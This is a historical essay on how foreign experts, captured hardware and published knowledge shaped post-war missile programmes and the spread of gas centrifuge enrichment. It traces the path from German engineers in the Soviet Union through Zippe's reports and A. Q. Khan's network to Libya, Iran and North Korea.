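The German engineers were still useful to the Soviet programme in 1947. On 18 October a joint Soviet-German team fired the first V-2 from Soviet soil, at Kapustin Yar in the steppe near the Volga, and it landed about 30 kilometres to one side of its target. Two days later the next one missed by about 180 kilometres. Ustinov consulted the Germans, and two of them, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, helped find the fault in the guidance system so that the tests could go on.

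| Tests | Missile | Launched | Reached target |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 1947 | V-2s assembled in Germany and near Moscow, mainly from German parts | 11 | 5 |
| October–November 1948 | R-1, a Soviet-made copy with a changed tail and guidance system | 12 | 7 |

*Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)*, a declassified American intelligence study, counts 12 launches in 1947, but Russian sources agree on 11. The success rate that year roughly matched Germany's wartime rate. These samples are too small to show that the Soviet copy of the V-2 was more reliable. More importantly, Soviet factories had made the parts, three years after the engineers began work at Bleicherode. Harrison dates successful tests of Korolev's own missile, the R-2, which had about twice the range of the V-2, to May and June 1949.

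By then the Germans had no part in building missiles. On Gorodomlya they worked on a series of designs, from an improved V-2 to missiles meant to carry a heavy warhead 3,000 kilometres or more, but none got past the preliminary stage. In December 1948 Gröttrup told visiting officials that continuing with the first design made no sense unless his team could do experiments. The officials praised the work but never built the missile.

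Harrison explains why Ustinov could not make better use of the German engineers. Soviet arms ministries normally set rival design teams against each other, but long-range missiles were too expensive for that, so Ustinov could carry only one design through to production. National pride stopped him from putting Korolev under Gröttrup, and he could not put the Germans under Korolev because Korolev did not want them. Korolev had spent six years in prison and had come out to find Germans building the rockets he had dreamed of.

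The Germans also learned that good work did not get them home. Mick describes how they first hoped to earn their return by finishing their tasks early, but were given new ones. Many then did only what their contracts required and stopped offering ideas. When Gröttrup refused to work on a new anti-aircraft missile, most of his colleagues refused with him. Those who volunteered moved to another laboratory and got home several years after the last of the others.

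The first group returned to Germany in 1951, and most of the others, including Gröttrup, followed by the end of 1953. The Soviet Union kept a few guidance specialists longer. American intelligence thought they stayed until at least 1956, while *The Forgotten Rocketeers* (Kokonos and Johnson, 2019) gives 1958.

### How much the Germans gave the Soviet Union

Harrison ranks the knowledge that a large long-range missile was practical as the Soviet Union's most important gain from Germany. He puts the captured missiles, documents and factories second and the German specialists last. He admits that this order is surprising. Economists usually expect skilled people to matter most when a country is catching up.

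He gives two reasons. First, a foreign input is worth only what it adds to the recipient's own stock. The Soviet Union already had rocket specialists, as well as workshops and working models over a narrower range, but nobody there had conceived of anything like a V-2. Second, the Soviet authorities wasted the people they took. A team had built the V-2, so much of the knowledge lay in how its members worked together, and deportation, isolation and distrust broke up the team.

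If Soviet engineers could already do what the Germans did, the loss of German teamwork mattered little. But if the teamwork was valuable, the low ranking reflects how the Soviet Union treated its experts and is weak evidence of what they could have contributed elsewhere.

The top of the ranking is also open to question. Soviet engineers had the concept in 1944, but their ministry disbanded the group that proposed to use it. As with the MAUD report on the atomic bomb, the information had no effect until someone with money wanted it. Once V-2s began falling on London in September 1944, every government knew that such a missile was possible. That knowledge may explain why so many countries started missile programmes after the war, but it cannot explain why some did much better than others.

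The contributions of the hardware and the people in 1945 and 1946 are also hard to separate. The Americans had taken most of the papers, so the Germans at Bleicherode partly replaced the missing documents. Without the Germans, the Soviet engineers would have had to work out more of the missile from its parts, as they had begun to do in 1944. They would probably have succeeded, but more slowly.

Ustinov's assessment fits this timing. Lavrenti Beria had asked how the Germans were being used, and on 15 October 1951 Ustinov replied in a top secret report, *Memorandum of D. F. Ustinov to L. P. Beria* (1951), that 166 specialists and 289 family members were on the island. He wrote that the specialists had given "considerable aid" in restoring the German designs, especially early on. They had helped to assemble ten V-2s, set up special machinery brought from Germany and taken part in the flight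 tests. Later they had built flight simulators and wind-tunnel instruments that his institute still used, and some of their design work had gone into Soviet missiles. But he judged that long separation from current science had made them less effective and that they no longer gave substantial help.

His ministry had caused that separation and wanted to get rid of an expensive and discontented group, so he had a motive to understate what they could still do. He had no obvious motive to exaggerate their earlier help, so his praise for the first period is good evidence.

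Others think the German influence lasted longer. Kokonos and Johnson argue that the Germans enabled the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States quickly and briefly pass it. They give most weight to the R-14, a 1949 German design for a missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres, which they say Soviet evaluators preferred to a rival Soviet design. According to Smithsonian magazine, the historian Olaf Przybilski sees the cone shape of the Gröttrup team's designs in the R-7, the first intercontinental missile and the rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957. However, Ustinov told Beria that the R-14 was not worth continuing because it was too bulky and left several problems unsolved. The R-7's similar shape also does not show that its designers copied the Germans.

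Zak notes that the Germans' first island design, the G-1, had a warhead that separated in flight and tanks that formed part of the missile's body, both of which later appeared in Soviet missiles. However, Korolev's engineers had settled on a separating warhead and one such tank for the R-2 by April 1947, before the Germans developed the G-1 in 1948. They could still have taken the ideas from Germans earlier. In the summer of 1946, Soviet officials asked for improvements to the V-2, and Gröttrup's group submitted about 150, most of them based on ideas from Peenemünde. The Soviet side accepted about half. Siddiqi thinks there was major German input into the early R-2 studies.

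*Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)* gives the Germans the most credit, concluding that they let the Soviet Union "leap years ahead". But much of its evidence seems to come from returning Germans, and it repeatedly limits its statements to what the Germans knew. Soviet security had kept them away from Korolev's work, so they were poorly placed to know what he had used from theirs.

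In *Rockets and People*, Chertok describes a Soviet team that quickly outgrew German technology, and he denied that the R-7 bore any German "birth marks". Kokonos and Johnson report that he also acknowledged that German help had saved years of design and development. Both claims can be true if the savings came early and included those from the captured missiles. Germany took six years to get the V-2 from a specification in 1936 to a successful flight in 1942, while the Soviet Union flew its copy a little over three years after opening the institute at Bleicherode. The difference makes a saving of some years plausible, though it doesn't measure the saving, since copying is easier than inventing and Soviet industry was in ruins. The German engineers alone saved less time than that, probably mostly before 1948.

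### The United States kept the team together

The American programme, later known as Project Paperclip, hired German scientists and engineers on short contracts and at first left their families in Germany. The Army sent von Braun and over a hundred colleagues to Fort Bliss, Texas. Between April 1946 and September 1952, it launched 64 captured V-2s from the nearby White Sands range in New Mexico.

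For several years von Braun's position in the United States was not obviously better than Gröttrup's in the Soviet Union. The US Army wanted German knowledge but had no settled plan for new missiles, while Stalin was putting large resources into them. Mick judges that in 1946 Gröttrup's group had better working conditions than von Braun's, and that Gröttrup had more influence over his own work.

Von Braun worked hard to keep his team together. The Army moved the group to Huntsville, Alabama, in 1950 and had it develop the Redstone missile, which first flew in 1953. The engineers brought their families over, and most became American citizens. A rocket derived from the Redstone launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, in January 1958. Von Braun later directed the development of the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon, and his colleague Kurt Debus ran launches at Cape Canaveral.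 Harrison thinks the German specialists were probably more important to the United States than to the Soviet Union.

Yet the United States, which had the best German engineers and the most missiles and documents, was slower to develop an intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union flew its copy of the V-2 in 1948 and an intercontinental missile in August 1957. The American equivalent, the Atlas, did not fly its full range until late 1958, and the Air Force and the aircraft maker Convair developed it largely without von Braun's team. Urgency explains the gap better than a NATO official's reported remark, on news of the Soviet missile, that "We captured the wrong Germans." The United States had bombers and overseas bases from which to reach the Soviet Union, and it put little money into long-range missiles until the mid-1950s. The Soviet Union had no comparable way to strike America.

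The two countries also lacked different things. American industry could make almost anything a rocket engineer asked for, but few Americans had experience of large liquid-fuelled rockets, so an intact team of designers filled a gap. The Soviet Union had designers but lacked factories. Siddiqi describes severe shortages of raw materials, an almost nonexistent industry for many of the R-2's parts, and engineers searching their own belongings for springs and screws. At NII-88 the roofs leaked, and some staff used equipment boxes as drawing tables. The Germans, another group of designers working on an island, could do little about these problems.

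### France and Egypt

France had a smaller industrial base than either superpower, and the war had damaged it badly. Dozens of German rocket engineers went to work for the French army at Vernon, in Normandy. Plans for a larger successor to the V-2 lapsed in the late 1940s, partly for lack of money, and the team turned to a modest research rocket, the Véronique. But France let the Germans work alongside French engineers for years, and some settled in the country. Their engines led to the first stage of the rocket that put a French satellite into orbit in 1965, and later to the engines of the European Ariane launcher.

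Around 1960 President Nasser's government hired German and Austrian engineers to build missiles that could reach Israel. One of the leaders, Wolfgang Pilz, had worked on the Véronique rocket in France. Egypt launched several rockets in July 1962 and paraded others in Cairo. The engineers could build a rocket that flew, but they could not give it a reliable guidance system. Egypt had no industry that made precision gyroscopes or suitable electronics, and the programme depended on parts and specialists from Europe. Israeli agents sent letter bombs and threatened the engineers and their families, while West Germany offered them jobs at home. Most had left by the later 1960s. The rockets never became usable weapons, and Egypt bought Scud missiles from the Soviet Union instead.

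Egypt treated its German experts better than the Soviet Union had. They came by choice, earned high salaries and could go home, but Egypt had neither the factories to make what they designed nor enough engineers to learn from them and continue their work. Israeli pressure and a shortage of money also hurt the programme, so the Germans' departure may not have ended it. Still, the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile four years after sending its Germans home. Its own engineers had learned what they needed by then, and that ability to learn is a large part of absorptive capacity. Foreign experts' skills would therefore rank last among the foreign inputs in a country with a strong engineering base and close to first in a country without one, where they would also be the hardest to keep.

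## The gas centrifuge, from Soviet captivity to Pakistan

The gas centrifuge came too late for the Soviet bomb of 1949, but it later made the bomb attainable for many more countries. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a weapon needs, and enrichment raises that share. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning a uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. The older method, gaseous diffusion, forces the gas through a very long series of porous barriers.

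R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compares the two methods in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s a few dozen people could build a centrifuge plant that fitted in a school cafeteria, ran on one diesel generator and enriched enough uranium for a bomb a year. According to Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, such a plant uses about as much power per square metre as a catering business, so it is very hard for outsiders to find. The same machines make fuel for power stations, which gives many governments a peaceful reason to own them.

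### From a prison camp to a published report

The United States had the first chance to build a working centrifuge. In 1941 its bomb project gave the centrifuge nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion. Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, led the work, but his machines kept breaking down, and the project dropped them in 1944. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, relates Kemp's finding that three mechanical changes would have cured most of the trouble, and that all of them used techniques older than the project. The Americans had the money and the workshops, but they did not find the right design in time. The changes look easier afterwards than they were. Houston Wood, a centrifuge specialist at Virginia, called the development "very hard work" in a press account that appears in History News Network's *Who Invented the Centrifuge?*

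Max Steenbeck, a German physicist, and Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, made the changes in the Soviet Union. In the summer of 1946 Manfred von Ardenne, who ran a laboratory of German scientists at Sukhumi on the Black Sea, got Zippe out of a detention camp and put him to work under Steenbeck, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. They and their Soviet colleagues started from the failed American design and had a reliable machine by 1953, according to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957. American intelligence was watching the Soviet programme closely but learned of the plant only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

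The first Soviet nuclear test came four years after the Germans arrived and eight years before the first centrifuge plant opened. It is therefore hard to believe some analysts' estimate, repeated in Nuclear Engineering International, that German work on centrifuges and other technology brought Soviet nuclear weapons forward by five to ten years.

Zippe and his colleagues left the Soviet Union in 1956 knowing the design from memory, and nobody in the West had a document that described it. An earlier returning prisoner, whom the CIA interviewed in 1955, had seen little progress and passed on a colleague's opinion that industry would never use the centrifuge, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). The successful design reached three countries in 1957, when American intelligence officers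 questioned one of the former prisoners, West Germany hired two, and Dutch engineers learned the main ideas in a long conversation with one at a conference.

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, then paid Zippe to repeat his Soviet work at the University of Virginia. He was there from 1958 to 1960 and rebuilt the machine largely from memory, according to the Nuclear Museum. The US government released his reports, the last dated July 1960, to the public. The Commission regarded its own centrifuge research as secret, but it doubted that the Soviet design would be of much use and found it inconvenient to classify a foreigner's reports.

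Over the next two decades Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil started centrifuge programmes. Kemp finds that almost all of them used Zippe's reports as their starting point, as Iraq's engineers did later. Anyone could write off for these reports, which contained knowledge that a few people had previously carried in their memories for two or three years.

A competent team could apparently work out nearly all of what the reports left out. In 1960 the Commission had Union Carbide, the company that ran Oak Ridge, build centrifuges of the Soviet type. The team never had more than 15 technical staff, none with any real knowledge of centrifuges, yet within 15 months it was running a cascade, a set of linked machines that enrich the gas in steps. A British team of about the same size, which also began in 1960 and had official American information, was about as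 fast. Australia began in 1965 with three people, never had more than six, and took almost six years, the slowest independent development on record.

The two efforts were closer in labour than those figures suggest. The Americans put in about 19 person-years (15 people for 15 months), and the Australians put in between 18 and 36 (three to six people for six years). The Americans could visit Zippe's laboratory, while the Australians started five years after he had left it. If personal contact had been essential, the gap in labour should have been much wider. Evidently, most of what Zippe knew could be written down, unlike the skill of the Berkeley cyclotron builders.

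### Early warnings and attempts at secrecy

The United States had blocked a centrifuge sale before Zippe left the Soviet Union. In 1954 Brazil secretly sent three chemists to West Germany, still under Allied occupation, to learn from Wilhelm Groth, who had worked on centrifuges for the German wartime nuclear project. Brazil also asked openly to buy three small machines from a German firm. Burr (2015), a historian at the National Security Archive, found the American records. The machines would have needed many years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but the State Department thought the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", and an Allied board refused it in November. After the occupation ended, West Germany could decide for itself, and Brazil got its centrifuges within a few years.

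Brazil's three centrifuges were of little use to it. At a closed hearing in August 1960, Senator Albert Gore Sr. asked whether Brazil really could not reproduce something it had bought. Charles Marshall, the Commission's director of classification, said Brazil lacked the knowledge to do so. Virginia, which had received Zippe, soon had a better machine than Brazil's. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of people over equipment as a channel, since the Brazilian machines were of an older and weaker type that was hardly worth copying.

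By then American officials had begun to see the centrifuge as a general danger. In February 1960 Union Carbide's analysts reported that "it would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant that could supply material for a few weapons. They estimated how long countries at three levels of industrial development would need to do this, and revised the estimates in 1964.

| Type of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, working alone | 1964 estimate, with knowledge of American work |
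|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Little industry | Egypt, Pakistan | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Not possible | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The analysts became more cautious between the two studies, perhaps because Union Carbide had by then built centrifuges itself. In 1964 they thought knowledge of American work would save an industrial country three years and an intermediate country two years. They expected a country with little industry to need knowledge, people and equipment, all from abroad. They named Pakistan in that group a decade before its centrifuge programme took shape.

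Other experts doubted that anyone would notice such a plant. A. E. Cameron, a chemist at Oak Ridge, wrote in 1961 that the chances of finding one were "very poor" if its builders meant to hide it. John McCone, the Commission's chairman, joked to Congress that a group of Chicago gangsters might be able to manage the technology.

McCone thought that secrecy might fail but was worth trying. In July 1960, the month of Zippe's last report, American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London to ask their allies to classify new centrifuge research. The West Germans agreed more readily than the Americans had expected, though they feared that secret nuclear research in Germany would look like a weapons programme. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch work, pointed out that German scientists had already published a great deal. He also said that the practical know-how was still private and might be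 the key to control, which reassured the Americans.

The story leaked to a trade newsletter, and in October the New York Times and the Washington Post reported on their front pages that there was a cheaper way to make a bomb. West Germany classified its work that month, and the Netherlands followed early in 1961. This unwritten "gentlemen's agreement" between the four governments covered only new developments. A Commission task force conceded in 1967 that a country might make significant progress using what was already public.

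Secrecy did limit knowledge of the better machines to a small group of people. By the end of 1966 only about 600 Americans outside the armed forces had held clearances for centrifuge work, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. From then on there was a simple centrifuge that anyone could read about and a series of faster, more productive ones that Western governments kept secret. Khan stole designs for the secret machines.

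### What Khan took from the Netherlands

Western European governments wanted centrifuges so that their power stations would not depend on American fuel. In March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo, which pooled their work, and in 1971 their industrial partners founded Urenco, a company that sells enrichment to power companies. As a commercial venture, Urenco relied on outside firms for engineering and parts, so its secrets were spread across many companies.

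Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for one of those firms, FDO, a Dutch engineering laboratory that served Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974, the year India exploded its first nuclear device, he gained access to secret centrifuge designs. According to a programme veteran cited by Nuclear Engineering International, the Dutch partner was in a hurry to set up a German machine and let Khan see a great deal of data on it. Khan left for Pakistan in 1975 with copies of designs for several machines, and he knew which European companies made the parts.

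Unlike Fuchs, Khan took his papers home and ran the programme that used them, so he was more like the returning students of other nuclear programmes. But he was a metallurgist who had seen other people's designs, and he had not designed a centrifuge, as Zippe had. Kemp cites the chief scientist and a former head of Pakistan's programme as saying that Khan's drawings lacked key manufacturing specifications. The programme had to compromise on the design, and its version performed worse than the simple machines that other countries developed for themselves. Khan's colleagues had quarrelled for years over who deserved the credit, so some of them had reason to belittle his contribution.

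Pakistan decided in about 1972 to seek a bomb. At first it pursued both plutonium and enrichment, and American pressure on its foreign suppliers of plutonium technology may have pushed it towards the centrifuge. According to Kemp, it had a small centrifuge project before Khan offered his help.

### What Pakistan bought

Albright and Hinderstein, two specialists in tracking secret nuclear programmes, describe Pakistan's industry in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (2006) as too weak to develop centrifuges or weapons "without extensive foreign assistance". Khan used his knowledge of suppliers to build a buying organisation. Foreign businessmen and engineers, many of them German, helped him, and most of the goods came from Europe. Swiss firms supplied vacuum equipment and a plant for handling the uranium gas, a Dutch firm supplied metal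 tubes, and a British firm supplied electrical equipment.

Many of these goods were dual-use, and the export rules of the mid-1970s covered few of them. Governments added items to their lists after learning that Pakistan had bought them. Britain, for example, tightened its rules after a member of parliament asked about the electrical equipment in 1978. By then much of what Pakistan needed had arrived at Kahuta, near Islamabad, where it was building its enrichment plant. The National Security Archive calls the American effort to stop the programme half-hearted, because Washington wanted Pakistan as a Cold War ally. Controls in this period therefore lacked complete lists and full political support, so their failure is weak evidence of what a determined effort might have achieved.

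Kemp cites an estimate that around 1983 Pakistan could make enough enriched uranium for about one bomb every two years. That was about eight years after Khan came home, close to Union Carbide's forecast of nine years for a country like Pakistan with foreign advisers, designs and equipment. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998. Khan later used the same network to sell centrifuges abroad. Albright and Hinderstein reported in 2006 that Pakistan, thirty years after its programme began, still depended on imported spare parts, special materials and instruments.

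### Could Pakistan have managed without its suppliers?

Kemp compared the twenty countries that he counts as having acquired centrifuges. Seventeen began with small, simple machines that need few export-controlled goods, and fourteen developed them without foreign help to a level suitable for making weapons. The independent programmes whose dates he knew took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to get a basic centrifuge ready for mass production. He infers that nearly any country could now do the same, and that controls on goods would not have stopped most of the programmes in his sample.

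On this view, Khan may have slowed Pakistan down. His stolen designs committed it to a machine that was hard to make and needed foreign parts, when a simple one might have been enough. Buying parts abroad also exposed the programme. Western intelligence found Pakistan's enrichment effort early, while China's first centrifuges, which it began building for itself in 1961, remained unconfirmed for decades. Kemp warns that a successful campaign against black markets could push governments towards machines they can build at home and hide.

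Albright and Hinderstein regard the imports as essential because Pakistani industry could not have made the parts. Kemp does not deny that Pakistan imported heavily, but he attributes the imports to the design it chose. The two sides disagree about how much industry the simplest adequate centrifuge requires, and whether Pakistan had that much in 1975.

Pakistan's heavy imports do not prove Albright and Hinderstein's case. A programme that can buy good parts has little reason to find out whether it could make worse ones, and Pakistan bought its parts for Khan's demanding machine. The imports therefore don't show whether Pakistan could have built a simpler centrifuge without them.

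Kemp's small teams are also weaker evidence than they seem. Fifteen people in Britain or the United States could get precision parts, instruments and repairs from nearby firms, so the size of the team leaves out what the project drew from the industrial economy around it. Most of the countries that began work after Zippe's reports were rich or already had large nuclear establishments. India, China and Brazil are the closest comparisons to Pakistan, but each had a broader industrial base. The sample may also miss countries that tried and failed without leaving a record, though it does include Libya, whose programme never succeeded.

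The secret American studies that Kemp cites support him on industrial and intermediate countries, but Union Carbide's analysts agreed with Albright and Hinderstein about Pakistan. His average of 25 months also isn't comparable to Pakistan's eight years, because it ends when a machine is ready for production, before anyone has built a plant or enriched uranium.

The dates may explain part of the disagreement. In MIT News' *3 Questions* (2014), Kemp said that technology had once been a real barrier, which "slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s". Pakistan began its programme in the middle of that change, when a country with little industry probably could not yet have relied on its own workshops. Albright and Hinderstein are therefore more likely to be right about Pakistan in 1975, and Kemp about a country with moderate industry today, which has better machine tools, computers and far more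 published research.

Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he accepts they still limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and hinder other routes to a bomb. He also thinks they add to the difficulties of governments that cannot organise a research programme, which he now considers the hard part. If he is right, controls on goods would work best against the countries least able to do without those goods, and Pakistan in 1975 was probably one of them.

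## Three customers of the Khan network: Libya, Iran and North Korea

Khan's organisation began by buying for Pakistan, but from 1987 it also sold. Its main customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya ordered the most but never enriched any uranium. Iran needed almost twenty years to get a plant running, then built an industry with about 22,000 centrifuges. North Korea seems to have bought the least, yet about ten years later it showed a visitor a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges.

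The Khan network's sales are the closest thing to an experiment in the history of proliferation, because one supplier offered similar goods to three very different countries. It is a rough experiment, since the customers started at different times and bought different packages, and Libya gave up its programme before its main order arrived.

### The supplier

Khan did little to hide his willingness to share what he knew. In the late 1980s he and his colleagues published technical journal articles on centrifuge parts and assembly, information that Western governments kept secret. Albright and Hinderstein think the articles may also have served as advertising.

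By the late 1990s the network could offer everything from an enrichment plant to the plans for a weapon. Pakistan supplied the know-how and, at first, machines that its own programme was retiring. European engineers and traders, some of whom had supplied Pakistan since the 1970s, found manufacturers. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan who lived in Dubai, organised the sales and handled the money. According to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, Libya's order was too big to fill with Pakistan's retired machines, so the network spread the work over about half a dozen workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. A factory in Malaysia made about 15 per cent of the parts, and its owners seem not to have known what they were for. The parts went to Dubai, where the network repacked them for Libya.

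Many of the people involved were ordinary engineers near the end of their careers. *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich 2006) draws on interviews by the journalist Steve Coll. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa, told Coll that he was three years from retirement and feared that reporting the work would cost him his job and part of his pension. Peter Griffin, a British supplier, said the world was safer if everybody had "a big stick". Perkovich thinks that greed was their main motive, but that the unequal rules about who may have nuclear weapons gave them an excuse.

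Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s without stopping him. They knew only part of what he was doing, and Pakistan denied everything, partly because Khan ran the plant that made material for the country's bombs. By 2003 the agencies had informants inside the network. On 4 October that year the BBC China, a German ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy, where American and Italian officials removed five containers.

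*AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the seizure gave the United States and Britain evidence they could show Libya without exposing all their sources. Libya publicly renounced its weapons programmes that December. Pakistan then arrested Khan under American pressure, and in February 2004 he confessed to selling to all three countries. Export licensing did little to end the network, which traded for sixteen years, partly by working from countries with weak controls, before informants betrayed it.

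### Libya: a plant in packing crates

Muammar Qadhafi, Libya's ruler, had wanted a bomb since the 1970s. His country had oil money, a small Soviet research reactor and very little industry. In 1997 it bought 20 complete centrifuges of an older model that Pakistan was replacing, and then 200 more.

Libya also ordered an entire enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges of a newer model, and a factory, code-named Workshop 1001, to make spare parts and more centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that the order came to about a million parts and that the finished plant could have made enough material for more than ten bombs a year. The package included training and technical help. In late 2001 or early 2002 Libya also received detailed drawings of a Chinese warhead from the 1960s, and two years later it handed them to inspectors in shopping bags from a Pakistani clothing shop.

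The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, examined the programme after Libya gave it up. Libya told the inspectors that it had first run a single centrifuge successfully in October 2000. By April 2002 it had linked nine, but it never put uranium through them. It took them apart and moved them for security reasons. Parts for the newer model began to arrive in December 2002. A year later Libya could not have assembled one complete machine from them, because the network had not delivered some of the parts that were hardest to make. A South African workshop had tried to make one of these parts and failed. Libya also said that it had never assessed the weapon drawings.

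RUSI notes that researchers disagree about why Libya got so little for its money. Some stress that Khan could ship machines far more easily than he could pass on the expertise to use them, which matches Dennis's doubt that anyone in Libya could have run the plant. Others blame the Libyan state. Qadhafi had dismantled much of its ordinary administration in the 1970s, and a government that cannot run its ministries may be unable to run a complicated engineering project even if it hires good engineers. The equipment was also poor. Much of it was second-hand, Khan had to replace some of it, and one of the two newer-model sample machines that Libya received in 2000 was unfit for use with uranium gas.

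The remaining explanation is that Libya stopped too early to be judged a failure. In 2005 Albright and Hinderstein estimated that it could have assembled the plant in another four or five years. This explanation may hold for the main order, since deliveries had been under way for only a year. But the estimate depends on the network solving its own manufacturing problems, and it does not cover the 220 older machines, some of which Libya had owned for six years.

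By Albright and Hinderstein's estimate, 500 of those machines could make about a quarter of a bomb's worth of material in a year, so 220 would have needed about nine years for one bomb, even if all of them had worked. They were useful mainly for practice. Libya barely used them for this, so weak absorptive capacity is the best explanation of its record up to 2003. Libya tried to get round that weakness by buying the ready-made plant, but the seizure meant nobody found out whether it could have worked.

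### Iran: nineteen years to a working cascade

Iran bought centrifuge drawings and sample machines in 1987, during its war with Iraq. It told the IAEA that the sellers had also offered help with making weapon components and that it had declined. In the mid-1990s it bought more documents and about 500 machines of an older model, and by 1996 it had drawings of a newer one. Iranian officials reported 13 meetings with the suppliers between 1994 and 1999.

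Iran has said that it first tested centrifuges with uranium gas in 1999, twelve years after it bought the drawings. The machines often broke. In 2006 Gholamreza Aghazadeh, who ran Iran's atomic energy organisation, said one reason was that technicians had assembled them with bare hands. The traces left on the parts were enough to unbalance a machine at full speed and destroy it, so the technicians began to wear gloves. This is a small example of something the drawings left out that a technician from Pakistan working beside them could presumably have told them on the first day.

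When IAEA inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003, they recognised a Dutch design with distinctive changes. Iran then suspended enrichment for about two years during talks with Britain, France and Germany. In April 2006 it announced that a cascade of 164 centrifuges had enriched uranium to the level used in power stations.

Albright and Hinderstein argue that Iran probably could not have developed centrifuges without the network, which let it skip difficult research. This is less certain given Kemp's finding that independent programmes took about two years on average to develop a basic machine, since Iran took far longer with foreign drawings and samples. The war, the suspension and the need for secrecy explain part of the delay. Khan's design may explain more, since it was hard to make and Iran spent years trying to run worn-out second-hand machines. But Iran went back to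 its supplier in 1994, which suggests that it still could not make its own centrifuges after seven years with the drawings. The purchases probably helped Iran, but it is hard to say by how much.

Once Iran's engineers had learned to make centrifuges, losing equipment delayed them only temporarily. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, and Iran replaced them within months. Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and by April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a higher level than before the agreement. The recovery was easier because Iran had stored many of the machines it removed. The programme also continued after attackers killed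 four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012 and, in 2020, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier work on warheads. Iran has developed at least ten centrifuge models since its first purchase, according to RUSI.

### North Korea: a small purchase by an experienced buyer

North Korea had already built its own reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and had separated plutonium from its fuel. Many of its physicists had trained at Dubna, the Soviet bloc's nuclear research centre. North Korea also had missiles that Pakistan wanted.

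RUSI estimates that Khan delivered around two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment to North Korea in about 2000. North Koreans also visited Khan's laboratory until at least 2001. Pakistan's government says these visits concerned conventional weapons, but engineers who spent time in a working centrifuge laboratory might have learned more there than from two dozen machines. Nobody outside the two countries knows what the visitors saw. Albright and Hinderstein think Pakistan's government is more likely to have known about this deal than about those with Libya and Iran.

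North Korea denied for years that it had a centrifuge programme. In November 2010 it showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a modern-looking plant at Yongbyon with about 2,000 machines. His hosts said they had started building it in April 2009. Few engineers could build 2,000 centrifuges from nothing in nineteen months, so North Korea had probably practised elsewhere first.

The programme is still growing. In September 2026 the IAEA reported a new building at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). It also reported that an enlarged annex had started operating at Kangson, near the capital. AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) adds that workers built the outside of a further extension at Yongbyon between mid-September and late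 October. Zwirko's *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the expansion a serious concern. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, so it works from satellite images and North Korean press photographs. These show buildings and some of the machines inside them, but not how well the machines work or how much uranium they have enriched.

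North Korea has also become a supplier. It helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007, and provided nuclear material for Libya through the Khan network. RUSI warns that North Korea could pose a threat like Khan's in future.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Libya | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | 1997 | 1987 | About 2000 |
| Main supplies | 220 older machines, parts for a plant of 10,000, weapon drawings, training | Drawings, samples and about 500 older machines | About two dozen machines and measuring equipment |
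| Trained staff | Few | A moderate number, some trained abroad before 1979 | Many, with experience of running a reactor and separating plutonium |
| Industry | Very little | Moderate | Poor but heavily militarised, with its own missile factories |
| Time spent | 6 years | 38 years to June 2025 | About 26 years so far |
| Result | Nine machines linked, no enrichment | About 22,000 machines and its own designs | Plants at two or more sites |

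The countries that bought more from Khan were, if anything, less successful, because a country with its own engineers had less reason to buy a complete plant. Iran and North Korea also bought parts and materials themselves on the world market, as Khan had done in the 1970s, so their programmes still depended on foreign equipment after he stopped supplying them.

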